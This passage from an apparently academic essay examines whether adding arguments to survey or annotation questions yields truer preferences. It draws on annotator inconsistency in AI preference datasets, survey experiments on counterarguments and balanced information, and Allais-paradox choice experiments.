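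Splitting the 90 tickets into groups of 85 and 5, and the 10 tickets into two groups of 5, helped much more. Students could then compare the urns line by line, and only 21% of those reading text and 16% of those with charts chose J. They improved without being given any argument, so some errors that people make on direct questions may need only a clearer description of the options, not reasoning-targeted questions.

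### Which reasons come to mind first

Query theory describes how people come up with reasons before they weigh them. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed it to explain why owners ask more for an item than buyers offer, as with the coffee mug. In their account, people work out a price by asking themselves a series of questions. The first question brings more reasons to mind and makes answers to the next one harder to recall. Owners first think of reasons to keep the mug, while buyers first think of reasons not to have it.

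To test this, the researchers asked people to list their thoughts and scored the order from −1 (all value-lowering reasons first) to 1 (all value-raising reasons first). Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When people had to start with the kind of reason they would normally list last, the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices shrank or disappeared. The result suggests that a question that asks for reasons can also bias the answer, depending on which reasons it asks for first.

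The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of opinions. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people hold a mixture of considerations about an issue and answer from the few that are salient when someone asks. Suppose that someone has ten equally strong considerations about a policy, six for it and four against. Each time she answers, she thinks of three of them at random and goes with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 80 contain at least two considerations in favour, so she'll support the policy two thirds of the time. The variation in her answers is noise, because her views stay the same throughout.

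Now suppose the wording always reminds her of one particular consideration against the policy. The other two come from the remaining nine, and she supports the policy only if both are in favour, which happens in 15 of 36 cases, or 42% of the time. The wording has changed her more frequent answer from "yes" to "no", which is format bias.

### Answers from people without an opinion

People sometimes answer a preference question when they have hardly any preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers had little connection with the answers they had given to the same questions months earlier. He concluded that many of them had no opinion. Such answers are known as non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

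Non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different remedies. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of settings, it can make sense to treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it. But if she has no view, her answers contain no information about what she values. A single answer doesn't show which is the case, and a forced choice between A and B hides the problem because she can't say that she has no preference.

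Judging two short AI replies is often easier than judging an abstract policy. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotators have real preferences when one reply is clearly better. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where annotators may be considering a question for the first time.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

To look for such answers in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which annotators give scores out of 100. PRISM annotators score an AI system's replies, and PluriHarms annotators score how harmful a user's request is. The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then looked for pairs of similar prompts with scores from the same annotator, and counted a pair as inconsistent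 if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator gave inconsistent scores to 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. In a wider pool of nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs, the inconsistency rate was 55%.

These rates probably overstate the problem. The annotator had scored the same reply twice in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. In the other 71, she had scored different replies, nearly always to the same prompt, and may have liked one better. In PluriHarms, the two prompts differed in harmfulness in four of the seven pairs. In one of these pairs, for example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while the other asked about pupils' personal details. The more detailed analysis in the appendix counts 106 of the 240 large gaps as correct because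 the annotator had given the more harmful prompt the higher score.

The strongest evidence from PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same reply from the same AI model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand and classed 25, including this one, as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which she could have seen as either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

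The researchers observed the inconsistent scores directly, but labeling them required interpretation. They labeled all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which is unsurprising because their main test was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such a message. But the annotator might have given the greeting 10 because it was trivial and 100 because nothing was wrong with it. Since the 44 cases include only inconsistent scores, they don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

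PluriHarms gives a better test of wording, because three of its pairs made essentially the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, both prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor beyond safe limits by manipulating its boron controls. One annotator scored the prompt that mentioned ignoring alarms at 100 and the one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdowns at 0.

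The averages for the three pairs help separate noise from format bias. In a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the individual shifts largely cancelled out, as noise does. For the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording moved the group in one direction. However, this is only one pair, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Someone might reasonably find one reactor request more alarming than the other.

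### Inconsistency and lenient judgements

Using a different measure, Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators are more lenient. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in the same number of scores drawn at random from all of that annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

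Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the others did, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Dropping the less consistent half, whose ratios were higher, would raise the overall average by about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

A high ratio can also come from careful judgement. Suppose the privacy theme included a question about which college a bank's chief executive attended and another about pupils' personal details. An annotator who gives them 6 and 51 has a higher ratio than one who gives both 60, if their other scores vary equally. She is also more lenient on average, though many people would find her scores more sensible. The link with leniency may therefore come partly from annotators who distinguish more between mild and serious requests.

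The same doubt applies to the finding that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To imitate the small groups that developers often use, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Some labels would probably change whichever annotators one removed, since a vote of five can easily go either way on a borderline prompt. Comparing these results with those from removing a random half would show how many of the changes are due to inconsistency.

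Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model, and they call this an open question. If lenient annotators are making finer distinctions, removing them could make the model worse. Developers also couldn't easily avoid the problem by recruiting different people, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

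### Could a better noise model solve the problem?

A defender of current methods can reply that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable judges. One way is to add a reliability term k to the Bradley-Terry formula for each annotator:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r_A − r_B)))

When k is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When k is 0, the probability is always 50%, so the annotator's answers have no effect on the scores. An annotator who answered at random would get a k close to 0, and the reward model would learn almost nothing from her answers. More elaborate versions also let reliability vary by item, so the same annotator's answers could carry little weight on greetings and a lot on medical advice.

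Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but think they leave out an important distinction between answers that contain no information about values and answers that contain information that depends on the wording. A developer should discard the first kind and respond to the second by asking a better question.

For random answers, the defender seems to be right, if the data include enough answers from each annotator to estimate k. Format bias is harder to correct. A developer could add a term b for the effect of the question, making the probability depend on r_A − r_B + b. But if every annotator answered the same form of question, a score difference of 2 with no bias fits the data exactly as well as a difference of 1 with a bias of 1. Asking the question in more than one form would help, but as with the mug, it would show only how the forms differ from each other.

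Some of these checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 ratings, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. This would reveal annotators who answer more or less at random. They also suggest writing a second version of 10% to 15% of the items and giving each version to different annotators to detect the influence of wording. This needs no extra ratings, but someone has to write the new versions and check that they ask for the same thing.

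## What an argument in the question changes

An argument in a question influences the answer, as do the wording, the response scale and whatever happens to come to mind. Suppose a council asks a resident to rate a plan to close her street to cars, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). If the question is direct, she thinks first about where she'll park. If the council asks her to rate the plan in light of an argument S in its favour, S can change her answer in at least four ways, often several at once.

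### Four routes from an argument to an answer

S may supply a fact she didn't know, such as that cars injured six people on the street last year. Of the ways S can change her answer, this is the most likely to improve it, because her considered preference depends on the relevant reasons, and she can't weigh a reason she has never heard. But a true fact can still mislead her. If five of the six injuries happened at a junction that would stay open to cars, the figure should count for much less than it seems to.

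An argument may instead change how much weight S gives to something she already knew. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a Cold War survey experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the country. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. The extra question contained no new information, but it probably made people think about treating both sides alike. Someone who cares about fairness might say that it corrected an oversight, while someone worried about spies might call it a distraction. A change in weights can move an answer towards or away from the considered preference, and it is hard to tell which without already knowing the right weights.

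S can also make the resident think for longer. In the earlier example, she has six considerations for the plan and four against. If three come to mind at random, she supports the plan two thirds of the time. If seven come to mind, she supports it in 100 of the 120 possible sets, or 83% of the time. Her answers become less noisy, but only if the extra considerations are a fair sample of what she believes. An argument about accidents may mostly remind her of other dangers, and then longer thought adds bias.

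Finally, she may guess from S what answer the council wants. A council that mentions only injuries probably wants to close the street, so she may raise her rating to be agreeable. This is a demand effect, and it moves her rating closer to her considered preference only by chance.

*Change for the Better* finds a similar gap in the case for deliberative democracy, which gives citizens' discussion a central role in political decisions. The case, as the paper describes it, is that deliberation is attractive in theory and changes people's opinions in practice. But those changes are improvements only if they mostly come about in the way the theory describes. The same condition applies when an argument in a question changes people's answers.

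### When a shift is an improvement

The algebra for bias and noise needs only one more term. Let b be the format bias of the direct question and s the shift that the argument causes. The answer is then v + b + s + e, and if the argument leaves the noise unchanged,

expected squared error = (b + s)² + σ²

The argument therefore helps only if

|b + s| < |b|

The bias that remains after the argument must be smaller in size than the original bias. So the argument must shift answers in the direction opposite to the original bias, and by less than twice the size of that bias.

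Suppose the resident's considered preference is 60 and her answers have a standard deviation of 5, so the noise adds 25 to the expected squared error. Because she thinks first of parking, her answers to the direct question have a bias of −15 and an expected squared error of 225 + 25 = 250. The accident figures raise her rating by 10 points, which reduces the bias to −5 and the expected squared error to 25 + 25 = 50. A vivid story about one injured child raises her rating by 40 points instead, which changes the bias to +25 and increases the expected squared error to 625 + 25 = 650.

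The council sees only the average answers, which are 45, 55 and 85. As with the mug prices, the gaps between them reveal nothing about b. If the resident's considered preference were really 85, the council would see exactly the same three averages:

| Question | Average answer | Error if she really values the plan at 60 | Error if she really values it at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 45 | 250 | 1,625 |
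| With accident figures | 55 | 50 | 925 |
| With the child's story | 85 | 650 | 25 |

The story is the worst of the three questions in one case and the best in the other. A large change might mean that the direct question was badly wrong or that the argument was too strong, and its size doesn't show which.

The condition is harder to meet when an argument adds noise, which it can do by confusing people. If the accident figures raised the standard deviation from 5 to 15, the error would be 25 + 225 = 250, the same as for the direct question, although averaging many answers would recover most of the benefit. The condition is also harder to meet because people differ in their biases. A neighbour without a car might have no bias, and the same 10-point shift would then raise her error from 25 to 125.

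Since researchers can't observe v, most of the survey experiments below use weaker checks. They test whether people give the same answer later, or whether their answers fit their other political views.

### Thinking first, without an argument

Zaller and Feldman came close to isolating the effect of longer thought. They used interviews with 457 people in May and 360 in June 1987, from a pilot study for the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey programme. The questions were whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, whether it should cut services to reduce spending, and how much it should do to help black Americans.

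A randomly chosen group answered each question in the usual way and then described what had gone through their minds. The rest heard each question and had to talk about the issue before answering. On job guarantees, for example, the interviewer asked what came to mind about the government ensuring a good standard of living for everyone, and then about letting people get ahead on their own. The interviewer then reread the question and recorded the answer. These "stop-and-think" prompts mentioned both sides but supplied no facts or arguments.

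The prompts brought more to mind. People who talked first made about 3.7 relevant comments per question, compared with 2.9 in the other group. Across the two interviews, about three quarters of the people who talked first expressed some conflict or ambivalence, compared with 36% to 48% of the other group, depending on the issue.

Much of this conflict doesn't show up in a single interview. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Zaller and Feldman found that conflict within one interview hardly predicted whether a person's answer would change by the next interview. Asking people whether they feel torn is therefore not a good way to find out whose answers are unstable.

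They expected people who thought first to give more reliable answers, and they tested this in two ways. One test measured how strongly a person's general views on social welfare predicted their answers. Among the most politically aware 40%, the effect of these views was twice as large in the group that thought first. Among the least aware 40%, thinking first did not increase the effect and may have slightly reduced it.

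The other test was whether people gave the same answers a month later. Zaller and Feldman report correlations between the May and June answers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement:

| Issue | Least aware, usual question | Least aware, thought first | Most aware, usual question | Most aware, thought first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantees | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Government services | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
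| Aid to black Americans | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Thinking first seems to have made the less aware people's answers less stable, and it made no clear difference to the others. The groups were small, with 32 to 62 people each. The comparison was also flawed, because the usual question let people say they had no interest in the issue and the stop-and-think version didn't. Among the least aware, 38% gave no opinion on the usual question, but only 4% did after the prompts. So the usual question had screened out many of the people with the weakest views, which could by itself explain the difference in stability.

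The flaw works against a gain among the most aware people, so the gain found there is more likely to be real. But agreement with one's general outlook is a doubtful measure of accuracy. Zaller and Feldman also review experiments in which people gave more consistent answers after placing themselves on a liberal-conservative scale, provided they already leaned liberal or conservative. So reminding people which side they are on can produce this consistency without improving their reasoning. Zaller and Feldman list the model's predictions and mark the one about careful thought as not confirmed.

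### Arguments against the answer a person has just given

Pollsters have long used a more forceful method, asking for a position and then presenting an argument against it. In a March 2017 poll for the Kaiser Family Foundation, which studies health policy, interviewers asked whether all private health plans should have to cover maternity care. Supporters then heard that some people would pay for benefits they don't use, and 28% of them gave up their position. Opponents heard that without the requirement, maternity coverage would become unaffordable for some people who need it, and 43% gave up theirs. These figures include people who moved to "don't know" or refused to answer.

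The example comes from Marshall's *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* (2018), which collected 287 such questions from American polls between 1973 and 2018. On average, 38% of people gave up their first answer, but the rate ranged from 2% to 86% across questions. Topic averages varied less, from 35% for retirement and social security to 50% for the federal budget.

A rate of 38% is high for people who had stated their opinion a few minutes earlier. Some of them would presumably have changed their answer if the interviewer had only repeated the question, so the argument probably didn't cause every switch. In Marshall's statistical model, the switching rate rose by about 4 points for each counterargument that a person had already heard on the topic, and by 9 points if the survey was online. It was 7 points lower if the original question was among the first five in the survey.

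The model predicts that 60% of people will switch if they favoured a policy on an unfamiliar topic, are asked late in an online survey, and have already heard three counterarguments. It predicts 21% for people who opposed a policy on a military topic, are asked early in an offline survey, and haven't heard any counterarguments. About 28 of the 39 points between these figures come from how and when the pollster asked. However, the model explains only about a fifth of the variation in switching, so the content of the arguments may matter a great deal. Marshall found that mentioning health, costs or a political figure made no reliable difference, but he had no measure of how good the arguments were.

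The online result also makes it less clear that people switch mainly to please the interviewer, since they should then switch less when no interviewer is present. Marshall had predicted that they would switch more, assuming that people don't like others to see them change their minds. Apparently, social pressure can also stop people from changing a bad answer.

Switching rates are also a poor guide to the final totals. If 61% of the people in the maternity poll had supported the requirement at the start, about 17 in every 100 respondents would have switched in each direction. A third of the sample would have changed their answer, but the totals would have stayed nearly the same.

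Jackman and Sniderman (2006), in *The Limits of Deliberative Discussion*, tested whether people who change their positions after hearing an argument end up with better ones. In an experiment within a large French opinion survey, they used what they call a one-exchange argument, in which a person takes a side on a policy and then hears a counterargument. They counted a position as better if it matched the person's general ideological orientation. The counterargument moved at least as many people out of matching positions as into them.

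A hypothetical example shows why this is not surprising. Suppose 70 of 100 people start on the side that matches their outlook, and a counterargument moves 20% of them, or 14 people, to the other side. To offset this, 14 of the other 30, or 47%, would have to move the opposite way, so people who start on the wrong side would have to be more than twice as easy to persuade. Jackman and Sniderman assumed that the arguments on the two sides were equally good, so any such difference would have to come from the listeners. The more accurate the first answers are, the more likely it is that arguing against everyone's answer will reduce accuracy.

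Their standard has the same weakness as Zaller and Feldman's first test, because it counts a left-wing voter as inconsistent for opposing one welfare programme, even with a good reason. Still, they directly tested whether a counterargument brings people closer to their wider views, and found no overall benefit.

### Balanced information before the question

The Information-Choice Questionnaire is the method most focused on supplying missing facts. Saris, Neijens and De Ridder developed it in the 1980s to ask the Dutch public about ways of generating electricity. It gives respondents information about several options and their consequences before they choose, and is also designed to help them use that information.

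Dutch researchers later applied it to carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from sources such as power plants and stores it underground. For *Informed and uninformed public opinions on CO2-capture and storage technologies*, a representative sample of 995 people received the information that experts considered necessary for a well-considered opinion on six versions of the technology. Another 327 people answered an ordinary questionnaire. The study found that the public was mostly unaware of the technology and knew little about how energy use causes global warming. People without the information tended to give opinions anyway, but these were easy to change and predicted little.

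An argument in the question can help most when the topic is unfamiliar. Someone who has never heard of carbon storage can hardly have a settled view of it, so her direct answer may be close to a non-attitude.

Besides informing people, the questionnaire changes the choice they face. *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands* describes a version in which 995 respondents acted as policymakers who had to meet the country's energy demand in 2030 while halving carbon dioxide emissions. They evaluated experts' information on seven options. Two used carbon storage, two improved energy efficiency, and the others relied on wind, biomass and nuclear power. This task makes a person compare alternatives that all meet the same target, so her answer could differ from her answer to an ordinary question even if she learned nothing. For example, she might dislike the idea of storing gas underground but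 prefer it to a nuclear plant.

One argument for the method is that informed opinions are more stable. *Informed public opinions on CO2 mitigation options in the Netherlands*, a report on a later study, argues that uninformed opinions change too easily to predict future ones or to be useful in serious discussion. But to show that informed opinions are more stable, researchers must question the informed respondents again some weeks later. Predicting opinions is also a different aim from finding people's considered preferences. If a company proposes a storage site near a town, the residents will hear about it from neighbours, campaigners and the company. Their opinions may then differ from those of people who read a balanced summary, even if the summary produced more considered answers.

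Experts also choose which consequences to include, so they have some of the influence of someone who writes a single argument. But a list of advantages and disadvantages makes it harder for respondents to guess which answer anyone wants.

### One side or both sides

Presenting arguments on both sides reduces a question's bias only if the argument the respondent had neglected shifts her answer more than the other one does. In the street example, the direct question has a bias of −15. If the council adds an argument about accidents that raises the resident's rating by 10 points and an argument about parking that lowers it by 10, the bias is still −15. But the parking argument may often have less effect, since the resident has already thought about parking. If it lowers her rating by only 2 points, the total shift is +8 and the bias shrinks to −7.

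The questions in the National Election Studies often include reasons for both sides. In the one on government services, for instance, respondents are told that some people want fewer services to reduce spending, while others want to keep services even if spending doesn't fall. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) used data from a 1989 pilot study to compare questions with and without such "issue frames". The frames changed the pattern of support on two of the four issues, but he found only modest evidence that they made answers more stable. As with the stop-and-think prompts, the evidence that answers changed was stronger than the evidence that they became more reliable.

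Hearing arguments on both sides also affects some people differently from others. According to Smets and Isernia's *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, Zaller's later theory predicts that when nearly all the information favours one side, people of every political leaning move in that direction, depending on how closely they follow politics. It predicts that when people hear both sides, those who follow politics closely tend to accept their own camp's arguments and move further apart. A one-sided argument is therefore more likely to distort the average answer, while two-sided arguments may leave the average unchanged but make people's views more extreme.

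Smets and Isernia tested this and two rival theories with EuroPolis, a deliberative poll held around the 2009 European elections. Participants received balanced briefing documents and discussed the issues in moderated small groups. The researchers surveyed them four times and compared them with a control group that hadn't been invited. On climate change and the European Union, participants' beliefs became more complex and nuanced. On immigration, deliberation seemed to strengthen the views they already leaned towards. They may have come to understand their own values better or found more reasons for a prejudice, and the stronger opinions alone don't show which.

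Debate goes further than a list of pros and cons because each side can answer the other. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives a second version of the holiday argument in which Alaska's advocate objects that Bali is too hot, and Bali's advocate replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Alaska's advocate then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but Bali's advocate wins by pointing out that it is January. Irving and Askell argue that if both advocates are good at predicting which objections would succeed, one short exchange is also evidence about the arguments nobody made, because Alaska's advocate would have used a better objection to Bali if there were one.

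This works only if the two sides are well matched, and it works best for facts that anyone can check, such as whether it is January. A debate about closing the street might establish how many injuries cars cause there and how many parking spaces the plan would remove, but the resident would still have to decide how many spaces to give up to prevent one injury.

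## Choosing again between gambles after an argument

In the closest existing tests of Irving and Askell's suggestion, people choose between gambles, see an argument or a conflict between their choices, and then choose again. Gambles suit these tests because the researcher can tell participants every prize and its probability. Participants then have all the relevant facts, so an argument that changes someone's choice can't have done so by supplying a missing one. Decision theory also has exact rules for when two choices conflict, and such rules rarely exist for political opinions.

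### The Allais problem

Much of this research goes back to the two choices that Allais put to Savage, who later reversed one of them. In Savage's version, the player draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each pair contains a safer and a riskier gamble:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First pair, riskier | nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
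| Second pair, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Second pair, riskier | nothing | $2.5 million | nothing |

Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first pair because they see no reason to risk a fortune. In the second pair they choose the riskier gamble, since they will probably win nothing either way and a 10% chance of $2.5 million looks much better than an 11% chance of $500,000.

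The sure-thing principle rules out this combination. Under this principle, if two gambles pay the same in some event, what they pay in that event should not affect the choice between them. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the player takes. If she ignores those tickets, the two pairs are identical, so she should choose the safer gamble in both or the riskier gamble in both.

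Let u(x) be the value that a person places on winning x. Expected utility theory multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results. Someone who plays safe in the first pair must then have

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2.5m) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2.5m) + 0.01 u(0)

Taking the risk in the second pair requires the opposite inequality. No values of u satisfy both, so being very cautious or very fond of money can't explain this combination of choices.

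The argument about the covered column is Savage's. Allais thought the common combination was reasonable. The argument for his view is that the last column matters because it changes what the player stands to lose. In the first pair, it guarantees $500,000 to anyone who plays safe, so someone who gambles and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune. Neither option in the second pair guarantees a fortune, so the player can't lose one this way. A reasoning-targeted question could include either argument, and the two support different answers.

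### Early experiments with arguments

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) describes a view, common in the 1960s, that people broke such principles because they misunderstood them and that reasonable people would comply after a proper explanation. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tested this by giving people decisions that were likely to produce violations, discussing the violations with them in person and letting them change their answers. But in a free conversation with an expert, it is hard to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the expert.

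In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of a conversation. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like the ones above. People who broke the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for it, and people who followed it read Allais's argument against it. When they chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. According to Bayle and colleagues, the usual interpretation afterwards was that violations mostly reflect stable preferences. With only 29 participants and no money at stake, the study is limited evidence for that interpretation.

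### Seeing a conflict without hearing an argument

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments, without giving them any arguments. The choices all came from one decision tree. In the tree, the student chose between a safe and a risky investment at age 35. The risky one was equally likely to go well or badly, and at 50 the student chose again between a safer and a riskier option.

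The students saw parts of this tree in seven formats. One format showed a plan as a two-stage gamble, and another showed the same plan with the final chances already worked out. For one pair of plans, 25% of students chose a particular option in the two-stage format and 43% in the other, although the payouts and their chances were the same.

When a student had chosen differently in two formats, the researchers showed her both choices and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in each. She could change either choice, both or neither. The researchers split the independence principle (a version of the sure-thing principle for gambles with stated chances) into six simpler parts so that she could judge the principle just by looking at the two questions.

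The students became much more consistent. Among the 237 who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. However, students still chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down the safe investment about as often as before, in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end.

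The students' explanations for their revisions are harder to interpret. For 45.7% of the revisions, they said they had made a mistake the first time, and for another 38.4%, they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both explanations as support for the principle, because the second suggests that thinking helped the students understand their preferences. But the second explanation could equally describe students who formed a new preference during the experiment.

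If the students were uncovering settled preferences, their final choices in the two sessions should have agreed more than their initial choices. Agreement was only slightly higher for the final choices, at 72.2% compared with 68.1%. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, which gave them a reason to choose differently. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. The procedure therefore improved consistency within a session much more than stability between sessions.

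### Wanting a principle and breaking it

A researcher can also find out whether people accept a principle before they learn that their own choices break it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this with 110 people, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They showed each principle as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries, and offered to use the principle to make a later choice for the participant. Under the independence principle, for instance, someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q must also prefer a coin flip between p and a third lottery r to a coin flip between q and r.

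Most participants (83%) accepted the independence principle. To check that people weren't accepting whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered its opposite, under which mixing in the third lottery reverses the preference. Only 14% accepted this opposite principle.

The participants then chose between real lotteries, and 75% of those who had accepted independence broke it at least once. Across all six principles in the experiment, people who had accepted a principle were no less likely to break it than people who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict next to the rule. Participants could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. A later online study with 500 people used a simpler version of the same procedure. The results below count conflicts, and one person could have several:

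| Rule the person accepted and broke | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposite rule, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite rule, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of such principles are often mistakes by the person's own standards. In the laboratory, people changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped independence. But they left almost half the conflicts unresolved, and some of them may have been tired. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

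The online results are a more serious problem, because people changed their choices to fit independence exactly as often as to fit the opposite rule, that mixing in a third lottery should reverse a preference. Hardly anyone could believe that rule after thinking about it. So changing a choice to fit a rule is weak evidence that someone values the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention and made noisier choices.

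The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the rule mainly convinced people who thought hard about it.

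### Two arguments that pull in opposite directions

An experiment at the University of Osnabrück in Germany repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people and real money. The participants chose between lotteries 30 times, and two of these choices formed an Allais problem in which tickets 26 to 100 paid the same. They then saw those two choices again with an argument for the opposite behaviour. The instructions presented the argument as the view of some economists but added that nobody had to follow it.

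Before the arguments, 60 people (41%) broke the sure-thing principle. Afterwards, 61 did, although 65 people had switched between breaking and following it. Of the 60 who read Savage's argument, 32 (53.3%) switched to following the principle. Of the 87 who read Allais's argument, 31 (35.6%) switched to the pattern he defended, and two others switched to breaking the principle in the opposite way.

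Before the arguments, people broke the principle in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 showed Allais's pattern and 11 showed the reverse (gambling in the first pair and playing safe in the second). The Osnabrück researchers concluded that it can be reasonable to break the principle, since people gave up the reverse pattern but not Allais's. However, the experiment supplied a defence for Allais's pattern and none for the reverse, so the arguments would favour his pattern if both had any effect.

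Savage's argument was at least as persuasive as Allais's, measured by the share of readers who switched. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people began with Allais's pattern and then read Savage's argument. Of these, 16 switched to following the principle, which is between 38% and 48%. Allais's argument led 31 people to switch from following the principle to his pattern, which is 36% of its readers. The researchers judged Allais's argument more persuasive because 31 is more than 16, but many more people had read his argument.

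For someone designing a question, it matters more that the result depends so much on which argument people read. If all 147 people had read only Savage's argument, and those who already followed the principle had kept following it, 28 people (19%) would have broken the principle at the end. If everyone had read only Allais's argument, and those who already broke the principle had kept breaking it, 93 people (63%) would have done so. A researcher could therefore report that most people accept the principle or that most reject it, using the same people, the same gambles and an honest argument each time.

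### Mistakes or deliberate choices

Bayle and colleagues reran the analysis on the original data and obtained the same main results as Nielsen and Rehbeck. Across all six principles, people had changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 47% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 20%. When Bayle and colleagues analyzed each principle separately, this difference held up for only two. One was transitivity, which forbids preferences that go in a circle. The other was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who picks p from p, q and r must also pick p when r is no longer available. They found no reliable difference for the separate independence principle, which is closest to the Allais debate.

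They also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, limited to irrelevant alternatives, which confirmed the original findings but with smaller effects. Their explanation is that people can easily see a violation of a simple principle but may not recognise one that involves mixtures of lotteries, even when someone points it out. If so, some people keep breaking independence because they haven't understood what it requires, rather than because they reject it.

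Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none. One rule was that a person should choose the same way when she faces the same question again. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 79% of 52 conflicts, but so few had accepted the opposite rule that there were only seven conflicts for comparison.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. Their main analysis covers 237 people in a Bonn laboratory and four principles, or 948 person-principle pairs. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the principle and changing her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ended up declining the principle and still breaking it. About a quarter of the pairs fell into one of these two classes, and of those 69.6% were intentional and 30.4%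 were mistakes.

The word "intentional" may be too strong for some of these cases. It includes people who declined a principle at the start, broke it and then changed nothing, as someone who had stopped paying attention would also do. Declining a principle is ambiguous too, because it meant only that the person preferred to make the choice herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that in their own version, a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway gains little by handing over the decision. Herweg and colleagues respond to the worry about fatigue by noting that people changed their minds about the principle itself in 29% of the intentional cases and only 3% of the mistakes. This means that many of the people in the intentional group were still making active decisions.

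### Why the results differ

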